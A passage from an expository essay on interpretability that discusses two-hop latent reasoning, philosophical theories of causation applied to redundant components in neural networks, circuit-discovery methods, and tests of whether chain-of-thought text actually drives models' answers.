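The second change was to make only the first fact synthetic. For example, Llama was trained on the statement that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite programming language. Llama had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no text had connected him with Hassan-Virtanen. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled the first fact more than 99% of the time and the second about 65% of the time. It answered the two-hop question without written steps about 20% of the time.

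Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence that language models can combine facts without writing out the steps. It is the cleanest evidence from the 2024 studies, though not every item rules out guessing. One of their examples gives Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, which a model could guess because Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, although her taste in programming languages would be harder to guess.

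They suspect that the model fails on the fully synthetic questions because it has to use the bridge in two ways. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to represent Hay as a word to output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs to use Hay as the input to another lookup, and the two representations may not match. Writing the name down solves this because the model then reads "Hay" like any other word.

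Later work supports this explanation. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that facts combine if training stores them in the form the second hop reads. New facts stored this way combined more often than facts the model already knew. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a model that runs its layers twice and passes the bridge to the second run as if it were an input word. When trained to predict only the answer, two of its three versions answered questions about new bridges almost perfectly, while a standard transformer answered almost none. But when the model was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then fell as the second hop got worse, even though the model could still recall both facts.

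Models can also fail at two-hop questions when the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens read three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a two-hop question. The transformers got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

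### Newer models

Those results are a poor guide to what the leading models can do. In a test with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which already has a successor, answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written reasoning. The older Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and it seems unlikely that a model would associate Tesla with radon directly.

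Anthropic has also repeated the bridge swap on more recent models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) uses a method that finds a direction in the activations for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to output the word, either immediately or later in the text, on average over a thousand varied texts. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

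The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the matching new answer rank first in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers compared swapping the bridge with swapping the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction already contained some "8", in which case swapping the bridge would also swap the answer. The bridge swap took effect earlier in the network, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the bridge before it has computed the answer. The comparison doesn't measure how strong any shortcut was, for the same reason as in the Dallas swap. The failures are also hard to interpret, because a shortcut may have kept the old answer in place, or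 the word's direction may have captured only part of the bridge.

Another experiment in the paper removes bridges without replacing them. At every position, the researchers deleted the ten most active word directions over a range of layers, except those for words that the intact model was about to output. With the widest range, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the same 50 prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. If shortcuts had been enough for most of these questions, the model should still have answered many of them correctly.

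However, the deletion may have damaged the shortcuts too. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so the deletion also affects questions without a bridge. The result probably still shows that few of the 50 answers came from a robust direct association. But its significance depends heavily on how many of the questions resemble the Dallas one, with two names that often occur together.

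### The written sentence about Dallas

Now suppose that a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin" before giving its answer. Both facts are right, and the sentence matches the compositional route. Suppose also that the model would have answered "Austin" from the direct association alone. The experiments above would bear on the sentence in different ways:

| Experiment | What it could show | What it would leave open |
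| --- | --- | --- |
| Find "Texas" in the activations before the model writes it | The model had worked out the bridge | Whether the bridge affected the answer |
| Nudge the activations toward "Texas" | The bridge pushes the answer in the expected direction | How much of the answer depends on it |
| Swap "Texas" for "California" | The bridge can override the association | Whether the association was enough without a competitor |
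| Ask for "the capital of Dallas" | The association may be enough | Whether the model used it for the full question |
| Use an invented town that the model has learned is in Texas | The model can take the route that the sentence describes | Which route it takes for Dallas |

The first three experiments also become harder to interpret once the model writes out the intermediate step. All the studies above asked for an immediate answer, so "Texas" could only come from hidden computation. After the model writes "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is", it can read the bridge from its own text, and only one hop remains. It could then get "Austin" from the written "Texas", from a "Texas" it had already worked out silently, or directly from "Dallas". Finding "Texas" in the activations would be expected, because the word is already in the text.

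A more informative experiment would disable the routes one at a time on the same question. Researchers would first remove "Texas" from both the text and the activations, without substituting another state. They would then restore it and remove only the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". If the model still answered "Austin" both times, and both routes had been active in the original run, the answer would be overdetermined, meaning that each route was enough on its own. The sentence would describe one route correctly and omit the other. None of the studies above included both tests, so they don't establish whether the Dallas answer is overdetermined.

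## Why counterfactual tests miss redundant causes

Ablations rely on an old idea about causation, that C caused E if E would not have happened without C. In law this is the but-for test. David Hume stated the idea in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory on it in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. Lewis called this relation causal dependence. To judge what would have happened without C, we imagine the world most like ours in which C is absent, keeping the past as it was until about the time of C. Similarly, an experimenter who ablates a component removes its output, leaves everything before it unchanged, and lets the rest of the network run.

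The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same effect. In a standard example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, and either stone would break it. If both stones hit at the same moment, the shattering is overdetermined. The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so by the but-for test neither throw was a cause. If Suzy's stone arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood, the case is called preemption. Suzy's stone clearly broke the bottle, but the shattering doesn't depend on her throw either, because Billy's stone would have broken it.

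### Lewis's replies

Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not required. In his 1973 theory, C causes E if a chain of events links them, with each event depending on the one before. He had in mind cases such as two assassins who take aim at a dictator, where the second holds back on seeing the first fire. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim. But the bullet in flight depends on his taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already held back.

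Suppose that a name mover head writes "Mary" into the residual stream, so a backup head in a later layer stays inactive. After the backup's layer, the answer depends on the name mover's contribution to the stream, because the backup can no longer respond if that contribution is removed. The contribution in turn depends on the name mover. This chain of dependence makes the name mover a cause of the answer, even if ablating it doesn't change the answer.

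Chains of dependence don't solve the bottle case, because Billy's stone is in the air at the same time as Suzy's, so the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of her stone's flight. In 2000 Lewis therefore replaced dependence with influence. C influences E if changes to C would change whether, when or how E occurs. If Suzy had thrown a lighter stone, the bottle would have shattered a little differently, whereas a similar change to Billy's throw would have made no difference.

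But Billy would have had an influence if he had thrown early enough to beat Suzy, so Lewis has to say which changes are too large to count. His account also counts too many things as causes. Rain in December may influence a forest fire by delaying it from January to February, but few people would call the rain a cause of the fire. In a language model, where many components shift the logits slightly, almost every component would count as a cause of every answer.

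Lewis didn't try to settle the case where both stones hit together. He thought people have no clear judgment about it, which made it a poor test for a theory.

### Holding other events fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took another approach, which describes a situation with variables and equations. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified their earlier versions. A set of events X is a cause of E if it meets three conditions:

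1. X and E both happened.
2. There are some other variables W (possibly none) such that, if we hold W at their actual values and change X, E no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of X meets these conditions.

When W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The earlier versions also allowed the variables in W to take values they didn't actually have.

When Suzy and Billy throw stones that hit a bottle at the same time, a simple model is enough, in which the bottle shatters if either of them throws. Changing one throw while holding the other fixed doesn't save the bottle, but changing both does. The two throws are therefore jointly a cause, and each is only "part of a cause". According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Halpern suggests that "part of a cause" is what people ordinarily mean by "cause".

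If Suzy's stone arrives first, the causal model also needs variables for whether each stone hits the bottle. Suzy's stone hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either stone hits.

| Change | Suzy's stone hits | Billy's stone hits | Bottle shatters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's hit held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
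| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the third row, Suzy's throw counts as a cause. Billy's stone didn't hit the bottle, so we may hold that fact fixed, and the shattering then depends on Suzy's throw. Nothing we could hold fixed makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's stone hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

The same calculation applies to a name mover with a dormant backup. In the minimal model of a backup described earlier, the name mover adds 5 points to the lead of "Mary" over "John", and the backup adds 5 points only if the name mover does not. The model answers "Mary" if the lead is above 0.

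| Change | Name mover | Backup | Lead of "Mary" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Name mover ablated | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Name mover ablated, backup held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup ablated | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The second row gives the total effect of ablating the name mover, and the third row gives the direct effect. Measuring the direct effect is therefore a Halpern-Pearl test in which W consists of all the later components, held at their original outputs. If removing a component changes the answer while W is held fixed, the component is a cause, even if an ordinary ablation doesn't change the answer.

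A component can be a cause even if its direct effect is zero. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small affect the answer through the name movers, so if an experimenter freezes the name movers, removing the S-inhibition heads has no effect. But the definition requires only that removing them changes the answer for some choice of W, the set of components held fixed, and the experimenter could instead freeze the backups alone, or nothing.

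The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer, which suits attention heads less well than it suits bottles. Based on Gong and colleagues' measurements, removing the name movers with everything else frozen would leave "Mary" ahead by only 0.05 points on average. The answer would therefore differ from prompt to prompt, even though the heads' contribution barely changes.

### Degrees of responsibility

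A graded measure comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. The degree of responsibility of a cause C for E is

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before E depends on C. If C is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote was decisive, but if five of the other voters had switched sides, the count would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have decided the election. Each voter's responsibility is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. After an actual 6–5 win it would be 1.

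By the same formula, if any one of five attention heads is enough to produce an answer and all five are active, each has a responsibility of 1/5. Ablating one head at a time would show zero effect for each.

When Suzy's stone arrives first, Chockler and Halpern give her a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. They use the original Halpern-Pearl definition, under which we can cancel Billy's throw, and this counts as one change. However, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which settings the model allows. If we may hold Billy's hit at 0 while his accurate throw goes ahead, we have changed nothing from its actual value, so her responsibility is 1. If we reject that setting as impossible, we have to cancel his throw, and her responsibility is 1/2.

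Freezing a backup creates a similar setting, because the backup stays inactive even though nothing in the network is suppressing it. Whether the name mover is assigned full or half responsibility depends on whether we accept a state that the network would never enter on its own.

### Objections to the Halpern-Pearl approach

**The choice of variables can change what counts as a cause.** Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match in it, and either alone would have burned it down. If the only variables are the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are a joint cause, like the stones that hit together. Halpern adds a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning", which is 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is now a cause by itself and the match is no longer part of any cause. Halpern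 considers this dependence on the choice of variables a strength, because the variables should reflect what we want to know.

This is a problem for interpretability because researchers can divide the same network into layers, heads, neurons or learned features, and the verdicts may not agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposed rules for choosing variables, including that adding variables should not overturn the verdict and that the causal model should capture the essential structure of the situation. The second rule is hard to apply when the causal structure is what we are trying to find out.

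**Whether one action counts as a cause can depend on the alternatives to another action.** In an example from Dyrkolbotn (2017), *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, one dose of poison is deadly. Julie gives Bob a full dose, Jane gives him half a dose, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her action alone would have saved Bob, so she is the cause and Jane isn't part of it. If Julie could only have given half a dose instead, Bob would still have received a full dose in total. Both women would have had to act differently to save him, so Jane is part of the cause, even though what the women actually did is the same in both cases.

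An experimenter faces the same problem when choosing an ablation. If we replace the output of the stronger of two heads with zero, the model may stop giving the answer, and the weaker head looks irrelevant. If we use the stronger head's average output instead, which may still carry half the signal, the model may keep giving the answer until we remove the weaker head as well.

Holding other parts of a system fixed can make something count as a cause even when its effects cancel out. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Copy suppression has a similar structure, because a name mover raises the logit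 of "Mary", which triggers other heads that lower it. If we remove the name mover but hold those heads at their normal strength, the name mover looks more important to the final lead of "Mary" than it is.

Halpern would exclude the antidote as a cause by considering how normal each imagined situation is, since an assassin who poisons coffee that contains no antidote contradicts the story. But a backup that stays inactive after the name movers are removed also contradicts how the network works. A rule strict enough to exclude the antidote might therefore exclude the name mover too.

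### Mueller on interpretability methods

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies these problems to interpretability. Mueller argues that simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life, but that neural networks are full of parts that act at the same time and often have similar effects. This would explain why engineers can delete many of a model's parts with little loss in performance.

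In one of Mueller's examples, two neurons both drive a third, whose response levels off. Suppose each adds 4 to the third neuron's input x, and the third neuron's output is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The output is 0.9997 with both active, 0.982 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Removing either neuron alone lowers the output by less than 0.02, so a researcher who tests one neuron at a time would dismiss both, even though removing both lowers the output by about 0.5.

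The two neurons may have different functions. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, while both make the model more likely to output the names of countries. They would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, so Mueller recommends testing on more varied text.

Preemption is easier to detect than simultaneous overdetermination. Researchers can find the active cause, ablate it and repeat the search, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads. When two causes are active together, ablating one component at a time may reveal neither, leaving researchers with no obvious component to start from.

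#### Chains of dependence

Mueller's other main point is that when each event in a chain depends on the one before, the last doesn't always depend on the first. In an example from Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been safe anyway. Lewis accepts that the boulder caused the survival, because his theory makes causation pass along chains. Those who find this absurd have a reason to prefer the Halpern-Pearl approach, which handles preemption without chains.

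An early neuron may strongly affect a later one that strongly affects the answer, yet have almost no effect on the answer itself. A bottleneck, which is a component that every route from the early neuron to the answer must pass through, helps guarantee that the early neuron's effect carries over to the answer. Mueller sees no reason to expect single neurons or heads to be bottlenecks, because so many routes bypass each one. The whole residual stream at a given layer could be a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to explain much.

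Researchers who keep only components with a measurable effect on the answer may lose the steps that produced an important intermediate result. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a very small model, contained a feature for "the next item" with no inputs. Mueller repeated the search, but looked for what affected that feature instead of the answer. Features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. Keeping every such local link would explain more but soon make the circuit too large to read.

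#### Two counterarguments and a concession

Mueller argues that the components these tests miss are not random, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A method that misses redundant components would then give a biased and incomplete picture of the model, even if it missed only a few in a large search.

The second counterargument is that the bottle examples treat causes as all or nothing, whereas effects in a network are continuous, so even a redundant part should have a small measurable effect. Mueller answers that small effects are easy to miss, and that researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which again treats causes as all or nothing. For example, any threshold over 0.02 would exclude both of the neurons above.

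Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same answer, their effects often add up, so researchers can still detect each one if they record logits and not only the answer. The problem is most serious when a later component's response levels off or when the experimenter uses a coarse measure.

### Removing several components together

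The most direct remedy is to ablate components together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. Testing every set is impossible even in this small model, and dividing the heads into neurons or features makes the number of sets far larger.

Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set by adding the component whose removal does the most damage at each step. This can fail at the first step if removing either member of a redundant pair alone has no effect. Conditional co-ablation avoids the problem when researchers already know one of the causes. Shapley values average a part's effect over all the sets it could join, so calculating them exactly requires testing a combinatorial number of sets, as an exhaustive search does. They can also divide credit among the steps of a written argument.

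### Noising and denoising

Patching in two directions can find some redundant causes without testing combinations. If two stones hit a bottle at the same time, and either would break it alone, noising removes one throw, as the but-for test does, and the bottle still breaks. Denoising starts from a run where nobody throws and restores one throw. The bottle breaks whichever throw is restored, so denoising finds both causes.

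When Suzy's stone arrives first, the result depends on what the experimenter restores. Restoring Billy's throw breaks the bottle, so the test would wrongly count him as a cause. Restoring his stone's actual miss has no effect. Copying a dormant backup's output is like restoring the miss. Mueller also recommends forcing inactive components to high activations. This could reveal that a component can act as a backup, but not what it actually did.

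Denoising can also miss components that the model needs, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds both components, because corrupting either one removes the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output alone doesn't restore the answer, but restoring the neuron's activation does, because that activation already includes what the head supplied. Denoising therefore tends to find enough of a circuit to restore the answer while missing earlier steps.

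### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues combined the two directions in their method for sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates. They illustrate the problem with a network of two heads that each output 1. If x is the sum of the two outputs, a later unit can act as a gate in these ways:

AND: max(0, x − 1)

OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

When both heads are active, x is 2 and the OR output is 1. The output stays at 1 as x falls to 1, so a method that estimates effects from the slope at x = 2 gives both heads an effect of zero. A greedy method that permanently deletes whatever seems useless does slightly better. It deletes the first head it tests, then keeps the second because deleting that one too would change the output. Which head it keeps depends on the order of the search, so different orders can produce different circuits that perform equally well.

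Two common goals for a circuit also conflict. Searching for a small circuit that reproduces the model's output tends to leave out redundant connections, because the smallest such circuit needs every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal breaks the model instead includes every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate.

To address this, Chen and colleagues scored each connection by its effects in both directions. They added this score to three existing search methods and tested circuits with 100 to 5,000 connections in GPT-2 small. The tasks were the name task, completing the end year of a war, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". Removing a circuit found with the combined score damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone.

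The combined score also made the results more consistent. The researchers repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections in the name task, the combined score reduced the average difference by about 90 connections with one method, 22 with the greedy method and 5 with the slope-based method.

The combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as noising circuits did, except with the slope-based method, where they did better. Chen and colleagues admit that this makes a practical advantage hard to show. But finding a second redundant connection can't improve a circuit's score on how well it reproduces the output, so the similar scores are weak evidence about whether the combined circuits are more complete.

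The gates fit earlier findings on the name task. OR gates almost always joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads of different classes. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The sorting used no information about these classes, so the match is some evidence that the gate labels describe real relationships. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which agrees with Mueller's view that parallel effects in language models are often additive.

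The method is less reliable for measuring how much redundancy a model contains. The labels depend on which direction finds a connection, so keeping too many connections from noising makes ADDER connections look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues keep equal numbers from both directions. This reduced such errors in their tests, but it is still an assumption that the numbers should be equal. The proportions of the three types also depend on the search method. The greedy method found nearly equal numbers of each, while another method found far more ADDER connections than either other type.

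Copying outputs in either direction could miss a completely inactive backup. If the name movers are working in both the normal and the altered run, the backup is inactive in both, so copying its output from one run to the other changes nothing.

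## Answers supported by both written reasoning and hidden computation

Counterfactual tests can also miss a redundant cause when that cause is a piece of text. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, information can get from the question to the answer in two ways:

question → written text → answer

question → answer

On the first route, the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back. On the second, it goes from the question to the answer within its activations, without using the written results. In the triangle example, the model could copy the 30 from its last written line while also recalling or calculating it internally.

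Finding redundant components doesn't establish that written reasoning and hidden computation were both active. Suppose two attention heads each copy the written "30" into the answer. An experimenter can remove either head without changing the answer, but deleting the text disables both. To show that the text and hidden computation are redundant, an experimenter must show that the model can reach the answer without the text, that the text is enough without the question, and that both routes were active in the same run. Most experiments test only the first condition.

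Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested separately whether the written reasoning and the prompt directly affect the answer. They changed the reasoning while keeping the prompt fixed, then changed the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, GPT-3.5 got 74% right with its own reasoning, 2% when the researchers put random numbers in it, and 100% with a correct worked solution. Adding a wrong suggested answer to the prompt made no difference. They concluded that only the written reasoning directly affected GPT-3.5's answers on this task.

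On sums of long numbers, GPT-3.5 got 78% right with its own written reasoning, 76% with random numbers inserted into that reasoning and 77% with correct working, but only 23% when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Bao and colleagues concluded that the written reasoning didn't cause the answer. The result with random numbers can't establish this alone, because corrupting one of two redundant causes would also have little effect. The result with correct working is better evidence, because if the written reasoning had been enough to determine the answer, correct working should have fixed most of the wrong sums, as it did for the word problems. However, they tested the direct route from prompt to answer only by rewording the instructions and adding suggestions. They never changed the numbers in the question, so they didn't test how much of the answer came directly from those numbers.

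Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked for the two routes inside Llama-2 7B. The model reasoned in several steps about invented categories, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. Several parallel pathways wrote the answer, drawing on both the facts in the question and the reasoning the model had already written. Heads that move information between related categories were in the first half of the layers, and those that write the answer were in the second half. *Opening the Black Box* describes the result as a shortcut from the question that runs beside the step-by-step procedure and joins it in later layers. This is good evidence that both routes can be active in one run, but it doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone, so the pathways could be redundant, additive or complementary.

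### Shortening and corrupting the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests that many later studies adapted. The researchers collected chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. For the first test, they cut the text off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. For the second, they inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and then asked for the answer.

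They scored each task by how often the answer differed from the original one, averaged over the points where they cut the text or inserted the mistake. Five of the eight tasks are shown here:

| Task | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by a mistake | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
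| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

Text can influence answers without improving them. On the logic questions it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

Lanham and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which the model produces after the answer is settled. They add that post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. The cutting test shows that the model could have reached the same answer without the rest of the text, but not that it ignored that text when it was there.

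On all eight tasks, inserting a mistake into the written reasoning changed the answer more often than cutting the text did. One explanation is that the model uses the text even when it could reach the answer without it, as it would if the written reasoning and the hidden computation were redundant. But the model also wrote a new ending after each mistake, and a new ending sometimes changes the answer even without a mistake, so the comparison is only suggestive.

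Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, ran a similar test on GPT-4. He took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, changed one number by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer was still right 68% of the time. Hidden computation of the whole answer can't fully explain this result, because GPT-4 still got 65% right on problems that it could solve only by writing out the steps. On those problems, the model more likely repaired the error as it continued. Readers of Gao's post suggested that it may treat a wrong number as a typo and continue with the number it would have predicted.

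### Three explanations for a surviving answer

Suppose we delete the line "the square root of 169 is 13" from the triangle solution, and the model still answers 30. There are three explanations:

1. **The line was idle.** The model remembered the 30, and the line had no influence on the answer.
2. **The line was one of several sufficient causes.** The written 13 and a silently calculated 13 both supported the answer, so the answer was overdetermined.
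3. **The model recomputed the line.** It used the written 13 in the original run, and worked out the square root again only because the line was missing. This is preemption.

Deleting a line of a model's written reasoning may leave its answer unchanged. If the line was unused, it describes something that didn't affect the answer. If it was one of several causes, it describes a real route to the answer but leaves out another. If the model recomputed the line's content in response to the deletion, the line may still describe the original run accurately.

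Lanham and colleagues' cutting test is compatible with all three explanations. Gao's result on problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning favors the third, at least when the error is a single changed number that the model can check against the question.

### Scoring individual steps

Gao also pointed out that changing one number at a time can miss causes that work together. A model might read a value from several places in the text and use the most common one. Changing the value in any one place would then have little effect. He proposed using Shapley values to divide the credit among them.

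Take two written steps that each state that the hypotenuse is 13, and suppose the model needs at least one of them. Write v(S) for the result when only the steps in S are present, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Deleting either step from the full text has an effect of v(1, 2) − v(the other step) = 1 − 1 = 0, so single deletion gives both steps zero. The Shapley value of step 1, averaged over adding it first and adding it second, is

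½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1, 2) − v(2)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

and step 2 also gets ½. The same calculation for two other arrangements gives:

| Arrangement | No steps | One step | Both steps | Effect of deleting one | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either step is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| The model needs both steps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Hidden computation is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

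Shapley values give credit to the redundant steps in the first row, but they can't distinguish them from the complementary steps in the second. The third row is a bigger problem for judging written reasoning, because when hidden computation is enough to produce the answer, every step gets zero, even if the model is also using the text. To share the credit properly, the experimenter would have to count hidden computation as a third contributor and be able to remove it while leaving the text in place. Each of the three would then get ⅓.

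Shapley values are also difficult to use in practice. Gao calculated them only for the numbers in a text, to limit the number of combinations. One reader objected that Shapley values assume the parts can come in any order, whereas the steps of an argument can't. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, reduces the computation by fitting a causal model to the parts of a text, so the number of runs is proportional to the number of parts.

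#### Changing a step and its context

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step in two settings. They slightly alter the numbers in the step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered as well. Each time, they make the model answer immediately and record the probability p of its original answer. Their True-Thinking Score is

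score = ½ × | p(step intact) − p(step altered) | with earlier steps intact + ½ × | p(step intact) − p(step altered) | with earlier steps altered

Suppose altering a step lowers p from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.26, whereas a test that left the earlier steps intact would have measured an effect of only 0.02. The score is therefore much better than single deletion at finding steps that duplicate earlier ones. But if the model can get the answer from the question alone, p stays high in all four conditions and the score is still close to zero.

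The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. They tested three open-weight models on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps were decorative, compared with nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's.

Some of these steps may matter more than their scores suggest. The model has to answer right after the step being scored, so an early step may score low because the model can't yet solve the problem from that point, with or without the step. Later steps in the full solution might still depend on it heavily. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps did score higher on average, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

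They also removed steps in groups. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. If the low-scoring steps had mainly been substitutes for each other, removing them together should have lowered accuracy more. Either these steps were mostly idle, or the remaining text or hidden computation could make up for their loss.

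A further experiment gives some evidence that the model was ignoring steps it could have used. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations of corrupted steps that hadn't stopped the model from answering correctly. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5, up to 55% of the answers to one set of competition problems became wrong, compared with 4% when they added a random direction instead. In a Llama model the figure was only 18%. Some of these changes could be general disruption, because the researchers counted any wrong answer, not just the one the corrupted step implied.

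#### Deleting sentences from frontier models' reasoning

Most of these methods need access to a model's probabilities or activations. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a simpler test in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* that works on closed models. They asked 16 models to reason step by step, then removed one sentence at a time and asked for the answer again. They measured necessity as the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. They also presented each sentence without the others, and measured sufficiency as the share of sentences that still led to the original answer.

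| Model | Necessity, judging reviews | Sufficiency, judging reviews | Necessity, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write decorative reasoning, but that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, use the steps they write to reach their answers.

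The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. The task was to classify a review as positive or negative, and the prompt always included the review. Random guessing would match the model's original answer about half the time, yet o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time when it had the review and one sentence of reasoning. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in most of o4-mini's replies. The researchers had already found a fault of this kind in another task, where correcting the program lowered Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

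The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, which would otherwise be the best example of redundancy within a text. It reportedly solved 2% of the maths problems when told to answer directly and 96% with written steps, yet removing a sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers. But it also scored 3% on the reviews when answering directly, far below chance.

The low necessity figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude are more trustworthy, because a missing answer should count as a changed one and raise necessity. Their high sufficiency figures are weak evidence about the sentences, because the prompt still contained the review and the models could have judged it without the reasoning.

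#### Does the redundancy bound follow?

Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that a model with several sufficient routes would also have low necessity, and they try to rule out this explanation mathematically. If there are k independent routes, each enough for the answer, removing one step disrupts at most one of them, or 1/k of the total, so they argue that necessity is at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity was 0.001 on the reviews, so they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 separate routes to judge a single review, which is absurd.

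The conclusion has the inequality backward. From their premise,

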